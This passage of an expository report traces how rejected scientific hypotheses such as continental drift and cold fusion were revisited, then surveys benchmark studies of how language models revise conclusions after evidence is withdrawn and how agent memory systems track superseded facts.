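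The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea earlier in 1963, but two journals rejected his paper as too speculative, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*. Vine later admitted that the idea had very little concrete evidence behind it at the time. An aerial survey of the Reykjanes Ridge, southwest of Iceland, provided better evidence by showing the predicted symmetrical stripes.

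Vine calculated the spreading rate there in two ways. The ocean extends about 600 kilometers on each side of the ridge, and volcanic rocks in Scotland and Greenland suggested that it began to open about 60 million years ago:

600 km ÷ 60 million years = 1 centimeter a year on each side

The stripes give a separate estimate of the spreading rate. The rate on each side is half the width of the central stripe divided by the time since the last reversal, which geologists then dated to about 700,000 years ago. At one centimeter a year, the central stripe should be 14 kilometers wide. Vine compared the observed pattern with the one predicted from reversals over the last four million years and estimated slightly less than one centimeter a year. The two methods used different evidence and covered very different periods, so their agreement strongly supported spreading. The combined rate for both sides,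 about two centimeters a year, is a hundredth of what Wegener had predicted for Greenland and Europe.

Such estimates depend on the list of reversals. Vine and Tuzo Wilson had first calculated 1.5 centimeters a year on each side of the Juan de Fuca Ridge, off western Canada. Their list lacked a short reversal that other researchers had not yet identified, so they matched some stripes to the wrong date. The corrected list gave 2.9 centimeters a year.

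In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan showed how to describe these motions as rotations of rigid plates on a sphere, and by the early 1970s most earth scientists had accepted plate tectonics.

### What a record of drift should contain

Wegener's theory combined several claims, which had different fates:

| Claim | Main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The continents have moved apart | Strips of land could explain the shared fossils | Geologists now accept the claim |
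| They pushed through the ocean floor | The floor is too strong | Geologists still reject the claim |
| Tides and the Earth's rotation moved them | These forces are too weak | Geologists turned to currents in the mantle |
| Greenland and Europe separate by about 2 meters a year | The longitude survey found no movement | Vine's estimate was about 2 centimeters |

A store with one entry for "continental drift", marked as rejected, would treat all four claims alike, and restoring the entry would bring back the mistaken claims along with the correct ones. Wegener argued that scientists should establish whether the continents moved before looking for the cause, so it was possible in 1912 to separate at least those two claims.

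Recording the objection to each claim would still not be enough. If a system had rejected movement because the ocean floor is too strong, and would reconsider only if that reason failed, it would never reconsider, because the floor really is too strong. The objection ruled out movement only if continents could move only by pushing through the floor. In de Kleer's terms, the nogood had three members: the continents moved, they could move only by pushing through the floor, and the floor is too strong. Hess kept the first and third and gave up the second. A system could do the same only if someone had recorded the second as an assumption, and in the 1920s it may have seemed too obvious to write down.

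The evidence needs its own entries too. The glacial deposits and matching rocks supported plate tectonics as well as they had supported Wegener, because those observations didn't depend on how the continents moved. His dates were less reliable. In 1943 the American paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson used fossil mammals to argue against drift, relying on Wegener's mistaken date for the opening of the Atlantic. Du Toit replied the next year that the ocean was much older. A link from Simpson's argument to that date would have shown that his result didn't count against an earlier separation.

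Hess's theory needed new measurements and someone to think of a moving ocean floor, so even a complete record would not have produced it. A system given such a theory has to recognize how it relates to the old one. Otherwise, it may mistake the theory for a repeat of Wegener's and reject it for reasons that no longer apply, or it may treat the theory as wholly new and never look up du Toit's evidence from rocks.

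## Cold fusion: a closed question reopened without a confirmed result

Cold fusion is the hypothesis that atomic nuclei can fuse inside a metal near room temperature and release useful heat. Most physicists rejected it within months of its announcement in 1989. Since 2015, Google, the European Union and the US government have paid for new research, which has produced better instruments and some surprising measurements of other effects. Nobody has confirmed cold fusion, whereas the bacterial explanation of ulcers and the idea of moving continents both returned with strong new evidence.

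### The 1989 claim and the attempts to repeat it

On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons held a press conference at the University of Utah. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and driven the deuterium into a palladium electrode. They said the cell gave off more heat than the electricity and any chemical reaction could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing.

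Physicists had two strong reasons for doubt. First, nuclei repel each other, and fusion measurable in a laboratory needs collision energies equivalent to more than 20 million degrees. Second, ordinary deuterium fusion releases a neutron about half the time. A cell producing one watt this way would emit nearly a trillion neutrons a second, a dangerous dose for anyone in the room. Fleischmann and Pons detected far too few neutrons to account for the heat they reported. Supporters later proposed an unknown reaction that makes helium and passes its energy to the metal.

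Many laboratories tried the experiment and most found nothing. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue in *Gatekeeping* that few of these attempts were true replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published how they prepared the palladium or calibrated the cell. The two chemists said that only 10% to 20% of their electrodes produced excess heat, whereas a well-known test at MIT used a single electrode.

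If one electrode in ten works, a single test will fail 90% of the time even when the claim is true, so one failure is almost no evidence against it. The probability of getting only failures drops below 5% after 29 tests (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). That calculation assumes the testers reproduced the right conditions. If nobody knows what those conditions are, a supporter can blame any failure on a missing one. This protects the claim from refutation, but it also means that surviving the tests does little to support it.

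Michael McKubre, a leading researcher in the field, wrote in 2008 that he knew of only one exact replication, published by Lonchampt's team in 1996. The team reported excess heat of up to 5% below 70°C, about 10% between 70°C and 99°C, and up to 150% at boiling. Heat is hardest to measure at boiling because droplets carried off by steam can be mistaken for evaporated water.

### Two government reviews

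A US Department of Energy panel reported in November 1989 that it had found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would provide useful energy, and noted that such fusion would require "an entirely new nuclear process". It advised against special funding or research centers but favored modest support for careful experiments through the usual channels.

The panel's co-chair, the physicist Norman Ramsey, threatened to resign unless his colleagues added a preamble. In it, the panel noted that supporters described the effect as inconsistent, so they could dismiss any negative result as an experiment that hadn't worked. Yet even one short, valid episode of cold fusion would be revolutionary. The panel therefore could not say that all the claims had been proved or disproved.

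In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess a survey written by cold fusion researchers. A third of the reviewers were completely or somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies. The reviewers agreed almost unanimously that funding agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals, though some researchers complained that no funding followed.

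Both reviews treated the claim as unproven but open to further tests, though its reputation among scientists was much worse. In 1990 David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, wondered in print whether mockery would have ended cold fusion sooner. The Caltech physicist David Goodstein described a 1993 talk in Rome by his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, who reported that excess heat appeared almost every time the ratio of deuterium to palladium atoms exceeded 0.85. The professors listened politely, but Goodstein thought they left with only the sad impression that a fine scientist was still obsessed with cold fusion. Scaramuzzi had given them a specific condition to test, but cold fusion's reputation kept them from considering it.

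### Google's search for a repeatable experiment

Google began funding a re-examination of cold fusion in 2015 and kept it confidential until May 2019. About 30 researchers at several North American institutions took part, at a reported cost of about $10 million. Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia was the lead author of their account in *Nature*. The researchers wanted a reference experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat and that would show unmistakable excess heat or nuclear products. They found no evidence for cold fusion, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019).

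The team examined three claims from the earlier literature:

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium produces excess heat when it holds more than 0.875 hydrogen atoms per palladium atom | Try to make such palladium and measure its hydrogen content | In water-based cells, only one sample exceeded the threshold |
| Nickel powder heated with a hydrogen-rich compound produces over 10% excess heat | Measure 420 samples over 16 months | No excess heat |
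| Pulses of deuterium plasma on a palladium wire produce tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen | Bombard wires for hours to weeks | No enhanced tritium production |

The nickel results are stronger evidence than the palladium results. For the nickel experiments, the team built devices that worked at up to 1,200°C and ran each experimental condition in four of them, so they could reliably detect excess heat of about 10%. A smaller effect could have escaped them, but the result counts heavily against the claim they tested. The palladium experiments barely tested the heat claim, because the team could rarely make the highly loaded palladium that was supposed to cause the effect. A store that recorded "Google found nothing" against cold fusion as a whole would lose this difference, and anyone who later learned to make highly loaded palladium would not know that the question was still open.

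The project had also produced nine peer-reviewed papers by the time of the announcement. The researchers corrected a calibration error that had led others to overestimate how much hydrogen their palladium contained, and published the design of their heat-measuring equipment. They concluded that continued skepticism was justified, but the dismissal of cold fusion in 1989 might have been premature.

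Messinger and colleagues credit the project with making the subject more respectable. The European Union funded two research programs from 2020, one with almost €4 million and the other with €5.7 million. The US energy research agency ARPA-E later divided about $10 million among eight projects. The agency said researchers were stuck because they needed a repeatable experiment to get money, and money to produce one. It prioritized detecting radiation over measuring heat, because small errors in accounting for heat can look like a discovery, while nuclear particles of the right energy are much more direct evidence of fusion.

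### Fusion driven by a beam

In August 2025 Berlinguette's group published another experiment in *Nature*. Their bench-top device fires deuterium ions into a palladium target, where some of them fuse with deuterium already embedded in the metal. An electrochemical cell attached to the target then loads more deuterium into it. According to UBC, this raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%, and one volt loaded as much deuterium as about 800 atmospheres of pressure would.

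The experiment used the electrochemistry of 1989, but the beam supplied the energy for fusion. With more deuterium in the target, incoming ions have more nuclei to hit, so an increase in fusion doesn't require a new nuclear process. Nature Asia gives the output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input, so the experiment did not confirm the heat that Fleischmann and Pons reported, which was not its aim. The science writer Philip Ball considers the team vindicated only in the view that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying even if cold fusion proved impossible.

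In December 2025, *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025) reported a more surprising result. The researchers fired much slower deuterium ions at palladium and titanium foils while loading the foils with deuterium from the other side. Below a collision energy of 2.5 kiloelectronvolts (keV), the fusion rate leveled off, although theory predicts that it should keep falling exponentially as the ions slow down. At 0.25 keV, the lowest energy tested, the rate was more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for bare nuclei.

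That ratio is so large partly because the predicted rate is almost zero. The actual rate was still many orders of magnitude too low for energy production. Electrons in the metal partly shield the nuclei from each other's charge, but the usual model of this screening didn't fit the results below 2.5 keV. The researchers suggest that screening may vary with depth in the foil, or that an unknown nuclear resonance may be involved.

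They also ran the electrochemical loading without the beam, which is closer to what Fleischmann and Pons did. The proton signal, the main sign of fusion in these experiments, fell to background levels.

*Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) describes a similar plateau below 2.5 keV, again with a beam. Claims of excess heat also continue. Ventura (2026), in *Cold Fusion & LENR*, reports an interview in which the physicist Jean-Paul Biberian described getting 10 watts of excess heat from 10 grams of metal powder. An interview with the experimenter is weak evidence, and other laboratories would have to repeat the measurement before it could settle anything.

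Physicists had been studying fusion in metals long before these results. *Nuclear fusion in muonic molecules and in deuterated metals* (2008) discusses unusually strong screening in palladium and notes that this screening could not account for the cold fusion claims. So part of the research continued under another name while the heat claim was discredited. If the plateau holds up, the comparison with continental drift is only partial. Geologists eventually accepted Wegener's central claim, that the continents moved, but the central claim of 1989, heat without a beam, remains unconfirmed.

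### The case for reopening, and the skeptics' reply

Messinger and colleagues base their case on inductive risk, philosophers' term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, they argue that the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence scientists should demand before risking it. Wrongly dismissing a cheap source of clean energy would be a very serious mistake. In their view, the 1989 panel, which asked only whether there was convincing evidence for cold fusion, should therefore have asked whether there was convincing evidence against it.

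They add that ridicule made the mistake hard to correct, because researchers who re-examined the evidence risked their careers. They think it highly probable that the early critics dismissed some interesting science, but are much less sure that a useful technology will follow. They acknowledge that their history is partial, meaning both incomplete and biased, and disclose that two of them work on an ARPA-E project.

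Skeptics reply that the claim has had a fair hearing. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), from Why Evolution Is True, agrees with the philosopher Huw Price, one of Messinger's co-authors, that one or two failed replications prove little. But it argues that there are now enough failures, together with the theoretical objections, to rule out taking cold fusion seriously. It also criticizes Price for citing the engineer Andrea Rossi, who would not let others take his device apart. Scientific American's *Genie in a Bottle* describes a field in which success is always close and every failure has an excuse.

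The argument from inductive risk is a good reason to run more experiments, but it doesn't make cold fusion more likely to be true. It also sets a standard that critics may never be able to meet because, as Ramsey explained in his preamble, no set of negative results can rule out an effect whose conditions nobody can specify. The skeptics have a stronger case against believing in cold fusion than against researching it, because an improbable hypothesis can still deserve a test. How much to spend on a test depends on how its cost compares with its possible benefit.

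### The missing denominator

Supporters of rejected ideas often cite outsiders who turned out to be right, such as Marshall and Wegener. These cases don't show how often rejected hypotheses are vindicated, because that also depends on how many hypotheses were rejected in total. Fifty vindications would be 10% of 500 rejected hypotheses but 0.1% of 50,000, and nobody knows which total is closer to the real one.

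This is selection bias, since cases make the list because of how they ended. Historians have written far more about the bacterium that causes ulcers than about Edward Rosenow's streptococcus hypothesis, which other researchers also rejected and which was never revived. The bias also distorts the picture of outsiders who turn out to be right. Marshall was stubborn and ridiculed, but so were many people who were wrong, and readers can't tell from a list that omits them whether stubbornness is a sign of being right.

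Lists of failures have the opposite bias. The chemist Irving Langmuir collected cases of what he called pathological science, in which researchers fooled themselves into seeing effects that weren't there. His examples can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate, any more than a list of successes can.

Counting every rejected hypothesis would be difficult even with complete archives. Continental drift contained several claims, only some of which survived, so it could count as one success or as a mix of successes and failures. Researchers may also revive some hypotheses that now count as failures.

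### Late recognition and medical reversals

Two large studies measure something close to the missing rate. In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues searched 22 million papers for ones that attracted little notice for years and then many citations. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and measured how far the count fell below the line each year. They divided each gap by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, and added up the results to get the paper's score. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0, while one with no citations for 20 years and then 100 in the next scores 950.

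Ke and colleagues found no sharp boundary between these papers and ordinary ones, and concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. But neglect is different from rejection. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics scored high, although physicists knew about it and debated it long before it received most of its citations. Citations also measure attention rather than truth, and a wrongly neglected paper that nobody rediscovers gets a low score.

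Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) studied medical reversals, in which a trial finds that an established practice works no better than a simpler or older alternative. They reviewed more than 3,000 randomized trials in three leading medical journals and found 396 reversals, roughly 13% of the trials.

This shows that accepted medical beliefs fail fairly often when someone tests them properly. We can't infer from it what proportion of accepted practices are wrong, because researchers don't choose practices to test at random, and many of the trials were of new treatments. It also doesn't show how often rejected ideas are right, because a trial that finds a common operation doesn't help refutes the case for the operation without showing that any particular alternative is right.

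### What persistence can prove

Cold fusion has kept a committed minority of researchers for more than 35 years. Whether their persistence makes it likely that they have found something depends, by Bayes' rule, on the unknown base rate, the proportion of rejected hypotheses that are true. Suppose that a true hypothesis keeps a minority of supporters for decades 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, so that persistence is four times as likely for a true hypothesis. These percentages are invented, as are the base rates in the table, which starts with 10,000 rejected hypotheses.

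| Base rate | True, with lasting support | False, with lasting support | Probability that a hypothesis with lasting support is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

With a base rate of 1%, persistence raises the probability that a hypothesis is true to only 3.9%, because false hypotheses far outnumber true ones. Even if every true hypothesis kept its supporters, the figure would be 4.8%. For persistence to raise it to 50%, fewer than about one false hypothesis in 120 could keep a lasting following. That seems unlikely when an effect comes and goes, since occasional measurement errors can keep supporters hopeful for decades.

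A better base rate would account for why scientists rejected the hypothesis. An idea dropped after one study with the wrong stain probably has better prospects than one that conflicts with well-tested physics, though nobody has measured either rate.

Direct evidence can change the probability much faster than persistence does. A repeatable experiment whose result was 100 times more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false would raise the probability from 3.9% to about 80%. A null result that was half as likely if the hypothesis were true would lower it from 3.9% to about 2%.

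## Language models told that a reason has been withdrawn

When the notice about reagent lot 7 arrived, the laboratory program had to stop relying on the bad assay and then check whether anything else still counted against compound K. A truth maintenance system does both by following its recorded justifications. A language model usually has only the text of the conversation, which still contains the withdrawn reason. Experiments since 2024 have found models both giving up conclusions that still have support and keeping conclusions that have lost it.

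### A candidate with a second reason

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open-weight models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read a message withdrawing part of the evidence, and answered the question again. The original evidence and the model's first answer stayed in the conversation.

The simplest task is to choose one of three candidates. The rule is to pick the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has priority, so the first answer is B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority, and the correct answer depends on the scores:

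| Case | A's score | B's score | C's score | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer should stay | 7 | 9 | 5 | B | B |
| The answer should change | 9 | 7 | 5 | B | A |

The models got almost every first answer right. After the withdrawal, their accuracy averaged 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. In the cases where it should stay the same, they dropped a conclusion that the remaining evidence still supported more often than they kept it.

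The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks. A model that always ruled out B and picked the best remaining answer would get every case in the second row right and every case in the first row wrong. OLMo-3-7B came very close, scoring 98.9% on the second row and 0.2% on the first. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only cases where the answer should change.

The averages also hide large differences between models. When the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-32B was right 97.8% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 91.1%, but Qwen3-14B only 17.1%. Qwen3-32B was the largest model Park and colleagues tested. They didn't test any frontier models, so their figures don't show how those would do.

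### Three harder datasets

The researchers also adapted three existing sets of reasoning problems:

- In bAbI, the model tracks where people are. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the first report leaves her in the garden, while withdrawing the second puts her back in the kitchen.
- In FOLIO, the model decides whether a conclusion follows from some premises. "Milo is an animal" follows from "every cat is an animal" and "Milo is a cat". It still follows if the researchers withdraw an unrelated premise about Anna, but not if they withdraw "Milo is a cat".
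- In ProofWriter, a conclusion can have several independent proofs. If Anne is blue and kind, and both blue people and kind people are quiet, then Anne is still quiet when only "Anne is blue" goes.

The table gives the ten models' average accuracy when they answered directly and when they wrote a brief reason before the second answer.

| Dataset | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, direct | Should change, with reason |
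|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The models show the same weakness on FOLIO and ProofWriter as on the candidate task. Even Qwen3-32B scored only 40.8% on FOLIO and 28.2% on ProofWriter when the answer should have stayed the same. Some of these errors weren't caused by the withdrawal, since the models often got the first answer wrong too. But accuracy still fell by about 32 points on FOLIO and 24 on ProofWriter. On bAbI the gap is reversed, so the models don't always overreact to a withdrawal.

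FOLIO probably makes the models look better at changing their answers than they are. Whenever an answer should change, the correct new answer is "Unknown", so a model that answered "Unknown" after every withdrawal would get all of these cases right. This may be why accuracy rose from 63.1% on the first answer to 81.3%. The test is also narrower than one with 500 independent cases, because the researchers made the cases from 24 original problems by changing names, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

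### Reasoning, reminders and training

Writing a reason before answering helped on every dataset. Across the four datasets, when the answer should have stayed the same, accuracy fell 30.3 points from that of the first answer if models answered directly, and 10.7 points if they wrote a reason first.

The models' written reasons show how they can still go wrong. In one example, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Two Gemma models chose X, explaining that its score of 774 was the highest. They had applied the right rule but left S out of the comparison, as though the message had withdrawn the candidate and not just the priority. In a ProofWriter example, Qwen3-32B correctly wrote that a statement could no longer be derived, then answered "False" instead of the correct "Unknown". Park and colleagues picked examples that many models got wrong, so these two don't show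 how common such errors are.

Reminders had much less effect. The researchers tried 13 instructions on five of the models, including one to use the remaining evidence and keep the previous answer if it still had support. Instructions of that kind raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the answer should have stayed the same. General advice to be careful raised it by 1.4 points, and another instruction to check the remaining evidence lowered it by 1.4 points.

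Training worked far better. The researchers fine-tuned the same five models on each dataset separately, using 250 base cases. When the answer should stay, average accuracy on new cases from the same dataset rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points. On the candidate task, Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8%. But training on the candidate task added only 2 to 6 points on the other datasets, and it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on FOLIO from 16.4% to 5.6%. The models may have learned each dataset's pattern without learning to check what support remains, and Park and colleagues leave that question open.

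### Keeping a conclusion that should go

Other studies have mostly reported the opposite error. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark, Belief-R. In one example, a model reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has an essay to finish. It concludes that she will study late. It then reads that she will study late in the library if the library stays open. Most people now say that she may or may not study late, because the library might close. If the new sentence instead says that she will study late in the library if she has textbooks to read, the conclusion stands.

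Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and averaged each one's accuracy on the two kinds of case. The best scored about 50%, the same as a model that never revised a conclusion would. Many of the smaller models almost never gave up a conclusion, and models that were better at giving conclusions up were usually worse at keeping them. However, the benchmark's correct answers depend on how people read the new sentence. In classical logic, the first two premises still entail that the student will study late, so a model that applied classical logic strictly would lose marks.

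*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tested the removal of support more directly, though only on 20 or 30 short problems and with models of up to about 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-1.7B always answered correctly after an edit added a premise that supported the conclusion, but never after an edit removed the supporting premise or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. When an edit should have changed an answer that Qwen3-4B had first got right, the model kept its old answer 60% of the time.

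Qwen3-4B was also one of Park and colleagues' ten models. On the candidate task, it was right every time the answer should have changed but only 29.2% of the time when it should have stayed the same. On ProofWriter, it scored 15.4% when the answer should have changed and 49.0% when it should have stayed the same. Some of the ProofWriter errors may come from answering "False" instead of "Unknown", but the contrast suggests that the same model can lean toward changing its answer on one task and toward keeping it on another.

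Models also usually fail to take back their own mistakes when nobody points them out. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer Hillary Clinton, even though it gives a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers of this kind from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then let each model continue writing after its answer. The models took back between 1.5% and 25.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the questions.

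To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using a model's internal activity. On the new questions, the classifier was poor at predicting whether an answer was correct but much better at predicting whether the model would take it back. Pushing this activity towards "incorrect" made the models take back answers more than 70% of the time, and pushing it towards "correct" made them almost never do so. So a model can have information that refutes its answer without it affecting what the model writes next. Yang and Jia left out models trained to reason at length, which often take back statements.

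*STALE* tested larger commercial models on memories that a later remark made out of date. In one scenario, a user says they cycle to work and, months later, mentions that they have broken a leg. The benchmark's questions ask directly whether the old fact still holds, assume that it does, or ask for help, such as a commuting plan, that depends on the new situation.

| Model and kind of conflict | Asks directly | Takes the old fact for granted | Asks for help |
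|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, related fact | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4, same fact | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, related fact | 9% | 2% | 17% |

In the "same fact" rows, both remarks are about the same thing, such as where the user lives. In the "related fact" rows, the model has to make a further inference, such as from the broken leg to the cycling. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the existing models tested. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models with stronger ones.

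The middle column matters most for a store of rejected hypotheses. Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually identify an outdated fact, but it often accepted the premise of questions that assumed the fact still held. A chemist who asked which compound to test next "since K doesn't block E" could likewise get an answer that accepts this premise, even with the notice about lot 7 in the conversation. However, some of the benchmark's expected answers are debatable. For example, one question asks for a bicycle maintenance plan, which someone with a broken leg might still want.

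### Withdrawn text stays in view

A program that reasons from a list of premises can delete one that has been withdrawn, but a language model normally still has the withdrawn sentence in its prompt. Most language models are transformers, which produce each new word by combining information stored for all the earlier ones, a process called attention. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that every stored entry takes part in attention, and that the standard transformer has no way to switch off outdated entries. A model can learn to give a withdrawn sentence very little weight, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

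The sentence can also have an indirect effect. In the candidate task, a model reads that B has priority before it answers "B", so the information stored for that answer may already reflect B's priority. Park and colleagues blocked attention from the last position in the prompt to the earlier answer. This raised accuracy by only 0.9 points in cases where the answer should stay the same, while blocking attention to the original evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. This suggests the earlier answer had little effect, but isn't conclusive, because other words in the prompt could still carry the same information.

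Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a long series of updates, each replacing an earlier value, and then asked for the latest values. Accuracy fell towards zero as the number of updates grew, and the wrong answers were values that had already been replaced. Telling the models to ignore earlier input helped only a little.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models with 46 categories, such as styles of visual art. The models gave a category's latest value 94% of the time when each category had three values, but only 3% of the time when each had 300. In 56% of the errors, a model gave an earlier value from the right category, and in most of the others it gave no value. Larger models were not reliably better. However, Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the latest values almost as well as the first ones, so the weakness isn't inevitable.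 The hardest version of the test also had 13,800 entries, whereas a conversation may contain only one withdrawn statement.

Even one false statement can be hard for a model to ignore. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions they could answer correctly on their own, but with misinformation added to the prompt. When told to correct any misinformation, the models did so 48% of the time and still followed it 31% of the time.

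The main result on the candidate task was that the models abandoned B even though both the withdrawn priority and the earlier answer favored it. Lingering text can help explain why models keep outdated conclusions, but it doesn't explain this result. The models seem to have treated the loss of one reason for B as a reason against it.

Deleting the withdrawn sentence can leave its influence in later messages. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a conversation in which a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, could see only the last five messages. The user gave their location in the first message, and the fourth message relied on it. The eighth message still contained information about the location, although the first was no longer in view. To remove the influence completely, a program would need to know which later messages depended on the first. A justification records this dependence.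 Instead of deleting the sentence, a program can keep it outside the prompt, in an external memory with status labels.

### When people forget the correction

People also return to claims they have given up, but mainly because they forget the correction. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2023) asked 612 people to rate 16 true statements and 16 false ones, such as that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. The researchers then told 410 of them whether each statement was true or false, with an explanation and a reputable source. These participants rated the statements again immediately and a month later, and reported whether they remembered each one as true or false.

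| Response to the false statements | Immediately | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the statement | 11.7% | 27.4% |
| Believed it, though they remembered the correction | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| Believed it, and thought the researchers had called it true | 4.1% | 15.6% |

The share of responses in which people misremembered a false statement as one the researchers had called true almost quadrupled, while the share in which they remembered the correction but rejected it hardly changed. Swire-Thompson and colleagues estimate that memory for the corrections accounts for 66% of the variation between people in belief regression, the return of an old belief. That figure is a correlation, and some people may have guessed what the researchers had told them from what they now believed. The order of the questions about memory and belief made no difference to the results, which counts somewhat against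 this explanation.

A chemist might remember the negative assay of K but forget the notice about lot 7, and reject K again. A language model with the whole conversation in its prompt still has the notice, so its errors must have other causes. But if a program shortened the conversation by dropping the notice and keeping the sentence "K does not block E", the model could make the same mistake as the chemist.

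## Agent memories that keep the facts they replace

A program that keeps an agent's memory outside the prompt needs a rule for handling facts that change. Suppose a runner tells an assistant that her best time for five kilometers is 27:12, and months later says she ran it in 25:50. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, use this example to separate two design choices. One is whether the program determines the current value when the new message arrives or only when someone asks for it. The other is whether it keeps or erases the old value.

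A program that stores every message and decides later which time is current may well answer 27:12, because the older message matches the question better and the newer one mentions the time only in passing. A program that overwrites the old time answers correctly, but it can't recover that time if the 25:50 turns out to be a timing error. A third kind decides which value is current when a message arrives, and keeps the old one. Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory service Zep, works this way, and so does Qin and Lu's program, Provenant Memory.

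| Design | When it settles the current value | What happens to the old value |
|---|---|---|
| Message archive | When someone asks | Stays, with nothing to mark it as old |
| Overwriting memory, such as the version of Mem0 that Qin and Lu tested | On arrival | Disappears |
| Graphiti | On arrival | Stays, with the dates between which it held |
| Provenant Memory | On arrival | Stays, with a link from the value that replaced it |

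### Valid time and recording time

When a memory keeps old values, their dates can refer to two kinds of time. Designers of temporal databases, which store the history of each fact, distinguish between them. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) defines valid time as the period in which a value was true, and recording time as the moment when the memory recorded it.

Suppose a user moves from Boston to Austin on 1 March but doesn't tell the assistant until 10 March. On 5 March the assistant recommends a restaurant in Boston. If someone later asks where the user lived on 5 March, the right answer is Austin. If they ask which city the assistant had on record that day, the answer is Boston, which explains the recommendation. To answer both questions, a program must track when each fact was true and when it was on record. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), Graphiti stores four dates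 with each fact, two for when it started and stopped being true and two for when the system recorded and retired it. According to *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026), the program Engram also stores a pointer from each new fact to the one it replaced.

The two timelines also distinguish an update from a correction. If the user moved, the Boston entry was true until 1 March. If the assistant misheard and the user never lived in Boston, the entry was never true, and only the recording timeline should show it. Revisions to scientific hypotheses should mostly be treated as corrections, because when a laboratory changes its mind in March about whether compound K blocks enzyme E, the compound's effect hasn't changed.

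### How Provenant Memory replaces and restores a value

Provenant Memory stores four kinds of node. An evidence node holds a message with its source and date. A version node holds one value of one attribute, such as "client budget: $30k", with its status and dates. An operation node records a change, and a tombstone node marks a withdrawn value. Each version links to its supporting evidence, the version it replaced and any competing alternatives. Each tombstone links to the version it marks as withdrawn.

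When a message arrives, a language model extracts the facts in it. The program checks whether each one concerns an attribute it already has, so that "5K PB" and "personal best over 5 km" share an entry. The model then chooses an operation:

| Operation | When it applies | Current value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | A new value replaces the old one | The new value; the old one becomes "superseded" |
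| Reject | The old value was wrong | The new value, or the previous one if there is no new value; the wrong one becomes "contradicted" |
| Contest | Two reports conflict and nothing favors either | The old value, with a flag; the new one becomes an alternative |
| Resolve | Later evidence settles the conflict | The winning alternative; the others become "contradicted" |
| Revoke | Someone withdraws the current value | The value it had replaced, if there is one |

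A sixth operation adds evidence for a value without changing it.

In Qin and Lu's example, the memory records a client's budget of $30k. After a message that the client has raised it to $50k, the program accepts $50k and marks $30k as superseded. A week later the user says that $50k was an error. The program revokes $50k, follows the link to the value it replaced, and makes $30k current again. A second retraction would take it back another step. A plain list of messages would contain both figures, but nothing identifying $30k as the value that $50k had replaced.

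Unlike Doyle's system, Provenant Memory restores $30k only because it came immediately before $50k, and doesn't check whether the evidence for $30k still holds.

### The retraction and conflict tests

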